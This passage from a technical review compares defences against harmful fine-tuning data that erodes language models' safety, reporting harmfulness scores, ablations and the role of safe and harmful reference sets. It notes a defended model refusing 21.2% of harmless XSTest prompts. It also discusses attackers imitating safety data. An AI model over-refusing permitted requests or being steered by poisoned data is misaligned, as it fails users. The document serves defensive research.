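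A change in the mix of difficult and easy examples could also have contributed. Fang and colleagues call an example difficult if the model's first answer was unsafe, and easy if it was safe. They use equal numbers of both when there are enough difficult ones, but difficult examples usually make up less than 10% of the generated data. If safety data is 10% of the 7,168 training examples, an equal split requires about 358 difficult examples. At 30%, it requires about 1,075. If only 400 were available, difficult examples would fall from 50% of the safety data at the 10% share to 19% at the 30% share. *GR-SAP* does not give the number available for Llama 3, so this explanation is a guess.

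Difficult examples reduced unsafe answers in a separate test with 10% safety data. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3's average rate of unsafe answers was 0.44% with the rewritten difficult examples, 4.53% without them, and 9.24% with no safety data. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison using one fixed refusal for every prompt, so that only the prompts differ. Hard prompts led to fewer unsafe answers than easy ones in all three models tested.

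The advantage can depend on what else is in the mixture. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares hard safety prompts with randomly chosen ones by the rate of successful attacks on WildJailbreak.

| Model | Hard prompts only | Random prompts only | Hard prompts, half benign data | Random prompts, half benign data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 2.1% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
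| 3 billion parameters | 1.1% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

Adding benign data made attacks more successful in every case, which agrees with the direction of the 1/λ term. It also made the models much less likely to refuse harmless requests. Hard prompts had a clear advantage in both models only when the training data included benign examples, as it does in ordinary fine-tuning.

A shortage of difficult examples still doesn't fully explain the *GR-SAP* result. Raising the share of safety data would not reduce the number of difficult examples, and easy examples alone gave some protection at 10%, so the extra easy examples would have to do some harm at 30%. Many of them may be harmless answers to delicate questions, which count as safe but don't teach the model to refuse. Zhang and colleagues, who also found that more safety data sometimes increased unsafe answers after training on GSM8K, suggest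 that a model can overfit to the few kinds of risk that the safety examples cover.

A sweep with equal numbers of difficult and easy examples at every share would test the first explanation. It could also measure the safety gap directly if it used OLMo 2, the only model in the *GR-SAP* experiments whose original safety data are public.

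## What happened to harmful answers when these methods were tested?

A bound on loss doesn't show how a fine-tuned model will answer harmful prompts, so developers have to test that directly. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* compares its method, Safety Optimal Transport, with plain fine-tuning and eight other methods on the same poisoned data. Safety Optimal Transport produced the fewest harmful answers. The details suggest that it reduced them by removing bad examples, and that its weights added little.

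### How the methods compare on the same data

Each run used 5,000 user examples, with 4,500 from an ordinary task and 500 from Anthropic's red-teaming dialogues. The four main tasks were general instructions (SlimOrca), sorting news stories by topic (AGNews) and two sets of maths problems (MetaMathQA and GSM8K). The data selection methods kept 4,000 of the 5,000 examples, and the models trained for two epochs with LoRA.

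Each fine-tuned model then answered 1,000 other red-teaming prompts. The harmfulness score is the share of these answers that the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged harmful. The task score is accuracy for AGNews and a language model's rating from 1 to 5 for the other tasks. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | SlimOrca, harm | SlimOrca, task | AGNews, harm | AGNews, accuracy | MetaMathQA, harm | MetaMathQA, task | GSM8K, harm | GSM8K, task |
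|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.426 | 3.764 | 0.291 | 0.876 | 0.371 | 3.457 | 0.403 | 3.954 |
| Random selection | 0.360 | 3.753 | 0.239 | 0.864 | 0.399 | 3.291 | 0.482 | 4.102 |
| DSIR | 0.235 | 3.806 | 0.090 | 0.757 | 0.075 | 3.485 | 0.076 | 4.109 |
| SEAL | 0.361 | 3.792 | 0.288 | 0.871 | 0.295 | 3.479 | 0.392 | 4.112 |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 0.648 | 3.621 | 0.251 | 0.821 | 0.249 | 3.559 | 0.132 | 4.015 |
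| Safety Optimal Transport | 0.197 | 3.895 | 0.054 | 0.859 | 0.033 | 3.602 | 0.074 | 4.114 |

The pattern was similar in the other three models. The next table averages the harmfulness scores over the four tasks.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | DSIR | SEAL | Bayesian Data Scheduler | Safety Optimal Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.30 | not reported | 0.04 |
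| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.69 | not reported | 0.21 |

Safety Optimal Transport had the lowest or joint lowest score in all 16 combinations of model and task. It also had the lowest score on a set of legal questions (0.105, against 0.259 for plain fine-tuning). DSIR, the only method here that explicitly estimates a density ratio, usually had the second-lowest score. Mixing in 100 safety examples without removing any data did little, lowering the average for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.37 to 0.34.

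DSIR's low scores came with worse task performance. Its accuracy on AGNews was 8 to 13 percentage points below that of plain fine-tuning in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy fell from 0.876 to 0.757. With Qwen3-8B, the GSM8K score fell from 3.890 to 3.115. Safety Optimal Transport usually reduced task performance much less, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy on AGNews from 0.899 to 0.818.

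Part of DSIR's benefit may come from training on less text. Fine-tuning on its 4,000 SlimOrca examples took about 18 minutes, while fine-tuning on other selections of 4,000 examples took 34. DSIR tends to give short texts higher weights, so its examples were probably much shorter.

Small differences in these tables mean little. Random selection leaves the share of harmful examples at about 10%, so its scores should be close to those of plain fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two average 0.370 and 0.373 over the four tasks, but on single tasks random selection scored up to 0.066 lower and 0.079 higher. The paper gives one figure for each combination and no measure of variation between runs. On GSM8K, Safety Optimal Transport (0.074), AlpaGasus (0.075) and DSIR (0.076) are therefore tied. AlpaGasus asks GPT-4 to grade the quality of each example and drops the worst. Several kinds of filter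 can find the red-teaming dialogues in this task because they look nothing like school maths.

### No score from before fine-tuning

None of the paper's tables gives a harmfulness score for the models before fine-tuning, so the score of 0.197 after fine-tuning on SlimOrca is hard to interpret. If the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.19 on these prompts, Safety Optimal Transport prevented nearly all the damage, but if it scored 0.03, most of the 0.197 came from fine-tuning. The same model scored 0.033 after fine-tuning on MetaMathQA with the same method, so this judge doesn't always give the model a high score. But learning to write answers like maths solutions could have changed how the model responds to harmful prompts.

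The test prompts also come from the same collection as the poison, although the paper describes them as unseen. Fine-tuning on 500 red-teaming dialogues trains a model to answer this kind of prompt, and filtering out the dialogues removes that training. The test is therefore a good measure of whether a method found the poison, but it gives less information about other harmful requests, such as those in another language or style. Safety Optimal Transport did take its harmful reference examples from a different dataset, BeaverTails, so it had to detect the poison without examples from the same source.

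### Removing examples or weighting them

Safety Optimal Transport both removes examples and weights the ones that remain. The paper tests the two steps separately on SlimOrca with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training data | Harmfulness score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 examples, equal weights | 0.426 | 3.764 |
| All 5,000 examples, learned weights | 0.377 | 3.745 |
| The 4,000 highest-weighted examples, equal weights | 0.205 | 3.834 |
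| The 4,000 highest-weighted examples, learned weights | 0.197 | 3.895 |

Removal alone gave about 97% of the full method's reduction in harmful answers. It scored 0.205 and the full method scored 0.197, a difference of eight answers in 1,000. That is within the sampling error, which is about 0.025 either way for a score of 0.2. Weighting alone scored 0.377, no better than the 0.360 from dropping a random fifth of the data.

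The learned weights differ too little between harmful and safe examples to have much effect. If training directly used the mean weights of 0.77 for harmful examples and 1.01 for safe ones, harmful examples would still make up 7.8% of the total weight, down from 10%.

When the paper's exponential formula is applied to weights that average 1/5,000, a typical harmful example gets only 0.005% less weight than a typical safe one. The appendix gives no other formula. If the code instead applied the exponential to weights that average 1, the harmful share would be 8.0%. In each case, the "learned weights" rows show results from something close to ordinary fine-tuning, and the difference between 0.426 and 0.377 could be due to chance.

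The ablation shows that mild weights do little, but stronger weights can help. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with Antibody, a Llama-2-7B model was fine-tuned on GSM8K data of which 20% was harmful. When the model had standard safety training and plain fine-tuning, a moderation model judged 23.94% of its answers to harmful prompts as harmful. Changing the earlier safety training lowered this to 13.02%, adding Antibody's weights lowered it to 4.44%, and a further change to the safety training lowered it to 1.24%. The weights reduced accuracy on the maths task from 16.00% to 13.83%, though plain fine-tuning reached only 10.90%.

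Hu and colleagues tested the weights of the Bayesian Data Scheduler in a similar way. The user data were movie review sentences labelled by sentiment (the SST2 dataset), with 30% harmful examples added, and the model also trained on safe answers to harmful prompts. With equal weights, 11.2% of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 1.2% with learned weights. The result depended on letting the weights vary freely. With 10% harmful data, adding a prior that pulled the weights towards a fixed value raised the rate from 1.2% to between 20% and 22%.

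The theory of overparameterised networks predicts that the effect of any positive weight on an example fades if training continues until the model fits every example. Antibody's harmfulness score stayed below 10% even after 100 epochs, far more than most developers would use. This is consistent with the theorems because they assume that training reaches zero error, and the model's loss on harmful examples remained high under Antibody. Antibody also changes the weights on examples as the model learns, and a weight can get so close to zero that it has almost the same effect as removing the example.

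Removing harmful examples depends on a filter finding them. Hu and colleagues asked a language model whether each example was harmful and dropped those it flagged. When 10% of the data was harmful, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 35.2% of prompts, compared with 33.7% for plain fine-tuning. With SAFT, a filter based on the model's hidden states, the rate was 27.6%. Both filters reduced accuracy on the user's task, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the loss of harmless examples.

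### Why SEAL did better in its own paper

SEAL barely improved on random selection in the comparison, and on Llama-3-8B its average was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning's. The original experiments by Shen and colleagues were more favourable to SEAL. In those experiments, GPT-4 chose between two answers to the same prompt, one from a model trained with the method and one from a model trained on all the data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the method's answer, so 50% means no difference. HH consists of dialogues from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and HEx-PHI consists of harmful instructions.

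| Method | Llama-3-8B, HH | Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | Merlinite-7B, HH | Merlinite-7B, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.8% | 56.3% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| DSIR | 57.6% | 54.0% | 62.3% | 56.4% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 58.0% | 64.5% | 64.4% | 62.9% |
| SEAL | 60.2% | 69.3% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| SEAL and mixing | 67.2% | 77.3% | 76.4% | 64.9% |

A win rate can't be converted into a rate of harmful answers, because GPT-4 may prefer a clearer refusal to a curt one, or a less harmful answer to a more harmful one. Still, SEAL clearly beat DSIR here and clearly lost to it in the later comparison.

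A likely reason for SEAL's weaker results in the later comparison is that it had only 50 reference examples, while Shen and colleagues gave it 112,000. SEAL ranks user examples with a model that trains mostly on the reference, which has more than 90% of the weight in Shen and colleagues' settings. With 112,000 SlimOrca examples, that model can learn what ordinary SlimOrca answers look like, so red-teaming dialogues have a noticeably higher loss. If the reference has only 50 examples, the model can memorise them and learn little else. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* reports that SEAL found hardly any of the harmful examples with the 50-example reference. If it dropped none of them, their share would rise from 10% to 12.5% of the remaining data.

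A small reference set doesn't explain why DSIR improved, since fewer examples should also make its word counts less reliable. The difference in measurement may matter more for DSIR, because a method can greatly reduce the number of harmful answers and still produce answers that GPT-4 doesn't prefer.

As a control, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Merlinite-7B on a random 20% of the data, which left the share of unsafe examples unchanged. The win rate, averaged over HH and HEx-PHI, rose by 15.2 points. SEAL's gain was 14.2 to 14.5 points when it kept 20% of the data and 15.7 to 19.1 when it kept 80%, depending on the model that computed the weights. Training on less data therefore gave much of the same protection, although it improved the user's task less than SEAL did when keeping 80%. A fair test of a filter needs a control trained on the same amount of text. For DSIR, even matching the number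 of examples doesn't ensure that.

### Why the Bayesian Data Scheduler did better in its own paper

The disagreement is larger for the Bayesian Data Scheduler. In the comparison, it made Llama-3.1-8B more harmful on SlimOrca, raising the harmfulness score from 0.426 to 0.648. Hu and colleagues had reported rates of harmful answers of around 1% in nearly every setting. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 SST2 examples and used a moderation model to judge its answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

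| Harmful share of user data | Plain fine-tuning | Bayesian Data Scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 1.3% |

The rate of harmful answers was still 1.5% when 90% of the user data were harmful. It also stayed low when the harmful data came from datasets other than the reference, and was below 1% when they came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

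When Hu and colleagues left out the safe answers to harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers was 77.9%, because the method had no way to learn which examples were unsafe. The number of safe answers mattered much less, since 100 were enough to keep the rate below 2%. It's unclear from the later comparison which safe data the Bayesian Data Scheduler received. If it received clean task examples, as Safety Optimal Transport does, it would have lacked the safe answers to harmful prompts that it most depends on. The later comparison also used different models and tasks from those Hu and colleagues used.

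A model that rarely gives harmful answers may also refuse too many harmless requests. Hu and colleagues tested for this with XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Their model fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts, including a question about poisoning a character in a video game. It complied with 11.0% of the unsafe prompts, but in the example they give, the answer counted as compliant rejected the prompt's racist premise.

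Hu and colleagues also ran DSIR, using safe answers to harmful prompts as the reference. The rate of harmful answers was 56.1% on SST2, 48.4% on AGNews and 46.2% on GSM8K, compared with 33.7%, 30.7% and 14.8% for plain fine-tuning in the same paper. The comparison is imperfect, because the plain model had a separate round of safety training first and the paper doesn't specify whether the DSIR model did. Still, DSIR would be expected to fail here because of the conditional shift problem. The harmful user examples and the reference contain similar prompts, so they share many words, and DSIR is likely to favour the examples it should remove. When the reference is made of clean task examples, it shares more words with the clean user examples instead, which helps explain why DSIR did so well in the later comparison.

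### When all the user data are benign

Filtering helps less when nobody has added harmful examples to the data. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 49,900 harmless instructions, using another harmless instruction dataset as the reference and keeping 90% of the user data. SEAL's win rate against plain fine-tuning was 52.6% on HEx-PHI, slightly below the 53.5% for random selection, and 52.0% on HH, compared with 50.2% for random selection. DSIR's win rates were 51.4% on HEx-PHI and 48.6% on HH. Shen and colleagues describe SEAL's improvement as slight.

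The other tests on benign data left little room for improvement. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on clean SST2 data, the rate of harmful answers was 1.3% with plain fine-tuning and 1.1% with the Bayesian Data Scheduler, a difference of two answers in 1,000. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on clean GSM8K data, the rates were 2.05% with plain fine-tuning and 0.95% with Antibody. Both tasks are narrow, and Seth and colleagues found that broad instruction data weakened refusals far more than maths did, so SlimOrca, a broad instruction dataset, would be a harder test. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* reports that its method beat plain fine-tuning on clean SlimOrca data, but only on an average of the safety and task scores, which could rise without any change in safety.

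Earlier work shows that the choice of benign examples can matter a great deal. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used keywords to remove harmful examples and refusals from two instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 of the remaining examples. GPT-3.5 scored the model's answers to 520 harmful instructions from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received a 5, the worst score. That share was 0% before fine-tuning.

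| 100 examples chosen for fine-tuning | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Most similar to harmful examples, by hidden state | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Most similar to harmful and least similar to safe examples, by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Least similar to harmful and most similar to safe examples, by gradient | 3.8% | 17.5% |

The 71.0% is higher than the 65.8% that He and colleagues got from 100 openly harmful examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems, and a random sample of maths did more damage than a random sample of general instructions. Seth and colleagues found the opposite with newer models and much larger datasets, so which data does the most damage may depend on the model and the amount of training.

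The last row is the closest to a defence, since it selects benign examples that resemble safe answers. On Alpaca it cut the rate from 13.0% to 3.8%. On Dolly it gave 17.5%, twice the rate for random examples, though results there varied widely between runs. Similarity to safe answers therefore doesn't reliably predict how an example will affect the model, and dissimilarity to harmful answers can be an even worse guide. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful examples, the least similar set gave a rate of 53.1%, against 46.6% for the most similar. Safety Optimal Transport gave a similar result with its push term alone, scoring 0.441 on SlimOrca against 0.426 for plain fine-tuning.

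These datasets contained almost no refusals, so selection could at best avoid the examples that did the most harm. A developer whose whole task is maths or lists may be unable to avoid them.

### Cleaning barely changes the variance

In the theory, reweighting becomes unreliable when the weights are very uneven. Filters avoid this problem because they change the data only slightly. If a filter removed exactly the 500 harmful examples from 5,000, the remaining 4,500 would each have a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and the second moment d2 would also be 1.11. The effective sample size (ESS) would be 90% of the original. Keeping 4,000 examples gives weights of 1.25 and an ESS of 80%.

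The table shows the covariate-shift bound for one fixed model at 95% confidence, assuming each selection rule was fixed in advance. The last row is the earlier example, where refusals make up 2% of the user data and 50% of the reference.

| Change to the 5,000 user examples | Largest weight | ESS | Margin of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5,000 | 0.035 |
| Remove exactly the 500 harmful examples | 1.11 | 4,500 | 0.037 |
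| Keep 4,000 examples | 1.25 | 4,000 | 0.039 |
| Move from 2% refusals to 50% | 25 | 392 | 0.13 |

Cleaning the data therefore loses almost no precision, but it also barely shifts the data towards refusals. If 2% of the 5,000 examples were refusals and the filter kept them all, they would make up 2.5% of the 4,000 that remain. The published successes come from the easy case, where P is the user's own task without the poisoned examples. They are not evidence that weights can turn ordinary user data into something like a refusal dataset.

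The ESS also does not predict how harmful the models are. Random selection, DSIR and SEAL all keep 4,000 examples with equal weights, so they have the same ESS, yet their scores for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K range from 0.076 to 0.482. On SlimOrca, Safety Optimal Transport's average of safety and task scores stayed near 0.8 whether it kept 10% or 90% of the data, a difference in ESS of about nine times. In Hu and colleagues' test with 90% harmful data, 100 of the 1,000 user examples were benign. Giving the harmful examples zero weight would leave an ESS of at most 100, yet the rate of harmful answers was only 1.5%.

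The bound gave no reason to expect otherwise, because harmful prompts don't occur in P when P is clean task data.

The remaining harm must have other causes. On SlimOrca, Safety Optimal Transport found nearly all the harmful examples after filtering out only a small part of the data, so the 4,000 examples it kept should have included very few harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful answers to 19.7% of the prompts. The benign examples may have weakened its refusals, or it may have already answered many of these prompts before fine-tuning. A few missed examples could also cause much of the harm. SAFT also found most of the harmful examples when it filtered out about a fifth of the data, but the model trained on its selection scored 0.395, almost as high as with no filter.

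## How much depends on the choice of reference?

Safety Optimal Transport found nearly all the harmful examples in the SlimOrca data when its safe reference was 50 clean examples of the user's task. With a different safe reference, the same procedure left the model more harmful than plain fine-tuning did. The bounds in the earlier sections don't rule this out, because they limit a loss on P, whatever P contains.

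Suppose a reference P consists of harmful prompts with replies that annotators have labelled safe, but 30% of the replies are harmful. A model that matches P perfectly has a safety gap of zero, yet it gives harmful answers to 30% of the prompts. The proofs still hold because they don't require P to be safe.

For a loss between 0 and 1, a guarantee on P carries over to another distribution, such as the prompts that users will really send, at a price:

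loss on the other distribution ≤ loss on P + total variation distance between the two

Collecting more data from P doesn't reduce this distance. Even a distance of 0.2 would exceed the margin of 0.13 in the example with 2% refusals.

### A general safe set in place of task examples

The table shows how Safety Optimal Transport performed with different references in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the user data were SlimOrca with 10% red-teaming dialogues.

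| Safe reference | Harmful reference | Harmfulness score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 SlimOrca examples | BeaverTails | 0.197 | 3.895 |
| 50 SlimOrca examples | A different harmful dataset | 0.194 | 3.836 |
| 50 SlimOrca examples | None | 0.224 | 3.780 |
| None | BeaverTails | 0.441 | 3.779 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.543 | 3.816 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | 0.426 | 3.764 |

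Changing the harmful reference made almost no difference, but changing the safe one raised the score from 0.197 to 0.543, which is worse than having no safe reference.

Part of the reason may be that the two references cancelled out. The ablation identifies the general safe set only as BeaverTails, which also supplied the harmful set. BeaverTails often has several answers to one prompt, some labelled safe and others unsafe, so the two sets probably had many similar prompts. The method minimises half the distance to the safe set minus half the distance to the harmful set. If the sets had the same distribution, this difference would be zero for any weights, and selection would be no better than random. But random selection scored 0.360, so cancellation alone doesn't explain a score of 0.543.

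The pull term could explain a result worse than random. A safe BeaverTails example is often a harmful prompt with an acceptable reply. The user examples most like it are probably the red-teaming dialogues, so the pull term would favour the examples that the method should remove. DSIR seems to have failed in the same way in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where the reference was safe answers to harmful prompts. Still, keeping all 500 harmful examples would raise their share only from 10% to 12.5%, and some of the difference from random may also be due to chance.

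### When the model trains on the reference

In mixing, the model trains on the reference directly, so the quality of the reference's answers matters more. In *GR-SAP*, Fang and colleagues compared safety data from several sources, with each making up 10% of the fine-tuning examples. One source was the model itself, which wrote requests it would refuse and then answered them. If WildGuard flagged an answer, the researchers replaced it with a refusal. To get the requests, they told the model that it had once refused a request on a given topic, asked it to repeat that request, and wrote the first few words of its reply for it to continue. They collected 512 continuations for each topic, then removed near-duplicates, off-topic requests, and text that was unusually predictable or unpredictable for a small language model.

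The whole process takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU. The other sources were BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, another public safety dataset. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks: two sets of maths problems, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that WildGuard flagged. All figures are averaged over four safety benchmarks, and those after fine-tuning are also averaged over the five tasks.

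| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Original safety data | Model's own data, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 14.01 | 2.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73 | 6.28 | 31.60 | 3.62 | not public | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.39 | 16.41 | 42.21 | 11.78 | not public | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.25 | 45.54 | 43.42 | 12.81 | not public | 13.68 |

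Using BeaverTails as the reference made three models much more harmful and barely helped the fourth. Aegis 2.0 helped every model except OLMo 2, which was already very safe, and the models' own corrected data helped all four. For Mistral, the difference between Aegis 2.0 and the model's own data is smaller than the variation between runs. Task accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, although Mistral's accuracy on medical questions fell from 56.93% to 52.71% with its own data.

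WildGuard both picked the answers to rewrite and scored the finished models, so part of the advantage may come from fitting this classifier. A second classifier ranked the four original models in the same order but flagged only 23.60% of Mistral's answers, while WildGuard flagged 37.25%. Only WildGuard scored the models after fine-tuning.

### What "safe" means in BeaverTails

Fang and colleagues built their BeaverTails reference from the training data by removing empty answers and those labelled unsafe. This filter is weaker than it sounds. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests automated safety judges, points out that BeaverTails labels the prompt and answer as a pair, so a harmful prompt can belong to a safe pair if the answer removes the risk. The annotators agreed on this label only 81.68% of the time.

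The larger release of BeaverTails also has about three annotations for each distinct pair. If Fang and colleagues used that release and filtered it row by row, a pair that two annotators called unsafe and one called safe would have stayed in the reference.

The source of the answers is another weakness. According to *Representation Noising*, they came from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model.

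An experiment in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the answers matter more than the prompts. After training on 52,000 general conversations without any safety data, the base Llama-2-7B model gave unsafe answers to 63.33% of the harmful prompts in HEx-PHI. Adding the 7,774 BeaverTails prompts with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 13% of the mixture, reduced the rate to 3.33%. The model and the judge differ from those in *GR-SAP*, but the share of safety data is similar and the effect is the opposite. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* also reports that BeaverTails worked better as safety data with only the refusals of harmful requests than with the full set.

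BeaverTails therefore seems to have failed for different reasons in the two papers. In *GR-SAP*, the models learned from its poor answers. Safety Optimal Transport never trains on its reference, so the more likely problem there is that the BeaverTails prompts resemble the poison. If so, replacing the answers with good refusals should fix the failure in *GR-SAP* but leave most of the failure in Safety Optimal Transport.

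Labels in other public datasets can mislead in similar ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to recheck two datasets in which annotators had compared pairs of answers. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because the label marks the safer of two answers even when both are harmful. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had often rejected an answer for being unhelpful. A push-pull method that used those rejected answers as its harmful reference would push the user data away from refusals.

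### Is closeness to the original safety data what matters?

Chen and colleagues' bound on the safety gap shrinks as the added safety data get closer to the original safety data. OLMo 2 allows a direct check because its original safety data are public. Fang and colleagues measured closeness on 10,000 examples from each dataset using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two collections of text are.

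| Safety data | Similarity of prompts | Similarity of answers | OLMo 2's unsafe answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own data | 0.455 | 0.646 | 0.50% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.316 | 0.219 | 2.53% |
| BeaverTails | 0.309 | 0.265 | 14.01% |

PKU-SafeRLHF, which wasn't used for training, scored 0.252 for prompts and 0.249 for answers. The model's own data are the closest to the original data and the safest, as the bound would suggest. But BeaverTails is about as close as Aegis 2.0, and it led to more than five times as many unsafe answers. MAUVE may not capture differences in how the answers handle harmful requests. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes safe answers in Aegis 2.0 that explain the harm, offer an alternative or redirect the conversation.

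Results for Llama 3 also suggest that closeness isn't enough. Using its own uncorrected data barely reduced the rate of unsafe answers, from 6.28% with no safety data to 5.91%. Dropping the unsafe answers from that data lowered the rate to 4.99%, and rewriting them as refusals lowered it to 0.58%. Rewriting moves the data away from what the model would otherwise generate, so most of the benefit came from correcting the model's behaviour. For OLMo 2, which had few unsafe answers to correct, the rate was 0.55% with the uncorrected data and 0.50% with the rewritten data.

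### Three claims about similarity

Three lines of work seem to disagree about whether similarity is good for safety, but they compare different pairs of distributions.

| Work | What it compares | Role of the first dataset | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Fang and colleagues | Added safety data with the original safety data | The model trains on it | Closer is safer |
| *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* | Safe reference with the user's task | It ranks the user's examples | Closer is safer |
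| Hsiung and colleagues | User data with the original safety data | The model trains on it | Closer is less safe |

All three can be true at once. A developer fine-tuning on maths could filter the data with clean maths examples, mix in refusals like those from the original safety training, and start from a model whose safety data look nothing like maths.

Hsiung and colleagues tested their claim by building their own safety training sets. They started with BeaverTails prompts answered by Llama-2-7B-Chat and selected the 1,000 or 5,000 examples most similar to the later user data, the same number of least similar examples, or a random set. They measured similarity as the cosine between hidden states at the last token. They trained base models on general conversations plus one of these sets, then fine-tuned them on the user data. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on HEx-PHI for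 Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples.

| User data | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
| SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 |
| 100 list-style instructions | 74.33 | 72.67 | 71.67 |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 |

Each difference is small. The scores move in steps of a third of a point, which suggests 300 test prompts and a sampling error of about 5 points either way. But the direction is consistent. A later version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* covers five models, and the least similar safety data gave a lower rate than the most similar in 35 of its 36 comparisons without an added defence. The exception is the last row of the table.

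Some of the gap existed before training on the user's data. With 5,000 safety examples, Llama-2-13B started at 16.67% on average for the most similar sets and 10.33% for the least similar. Llama-2-7B is a cleaner test because its starting rates were nearly equal, at 7.00% and 6.67%.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the model overfits when the safety data and the user data are alike. Conflicting answers could also contribute. User data that pair similar prompts with compliant answers would overwrite what the model learned from the safety data, whereas added refusals would reinforce it. Greater similarity can't always weaken safety, because user data identical to the original safety data would hardly teach a model to stop refusing.

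These results don't justify discarding safety data that resemble the task. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B gave 32.33% unsafe answers if its safety training had used all 7,774 examples, and 39.67% if it had used only the 5,000 least similar to the task. Mixing safety examples into the user data also had a larger effect than similarity did. When they made up 3% of the Alpaca mixture, the unsafe rate fell from 44.67% to 27.67% for the model trained on the most similar safety data, and from 39.67% to 17.33% for the one trained on the least similar.

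Because user data that resembles the safety data poses a risk, Hsiung and colleagues recommend keeping safety data confidential so that attackers can't imitate it. *GR-SAP* suggests that secrecy offers limited protection, since OLMo 2 produced data fairly similar to its safety data when asked about its own refusals.

### What the reference leaves out

A reference gives no information about kinds of harm, languages or phrasings that it lacks. If 5% of the harmful prompts that users send are in a language absent from P, a model could comply with all of them without any change in its loss on P. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* similarly warns that its weights may be wrong for kinds of harm that its harmful reference doesn't cover. In its experiments, 10 to 50 safe examples were enough for nearly the best result, but the harmful reference had to be much larger.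 There are many kinds of harm, whereas clean examples of one task tend to look alike.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* measured how much coverage helps when a developer can add only a few examples. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus safety examples chosen in different ways. A reward model scored the answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without safety data, the average score was 2.37.

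| Safety examples added | 50 | 150 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 2.16 | 1.48 | 0.57 |
| Balanced across kinds of harm | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| Balanced, and only refusals of harmful requests | 2.07 | 1.19 | 0.53 |

Balancing the safety data across kinds of harm helped most at 150 examples and made little difference at 1,000, where a random sample covers the common kinds anyway. The test prompts come from BeaverTails, and the balancing also used its categories, so the experiment doesn't show how the models handle kinds of harm missing from the safety data.

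Models can generalise beyond their reference. Llama 3's own corrected data protected it on WildJailbreak during maths training, although the procedure for generating that data includes no instruction to write jailbreak prompts. But the procedure uses English instructions and a fixed list of topics, and no theorem guarantees the same protection in other languages or on other topics.

A reference can also leave out harmless requests. If P contains only refusals, a model that refuses everything fits it perfectly. In the example where 2% of the user data are refusals, reweighting toward this P would give each refusal a weight of 50 and every other example a weight of zero, so the model would no longer train on the user's task.

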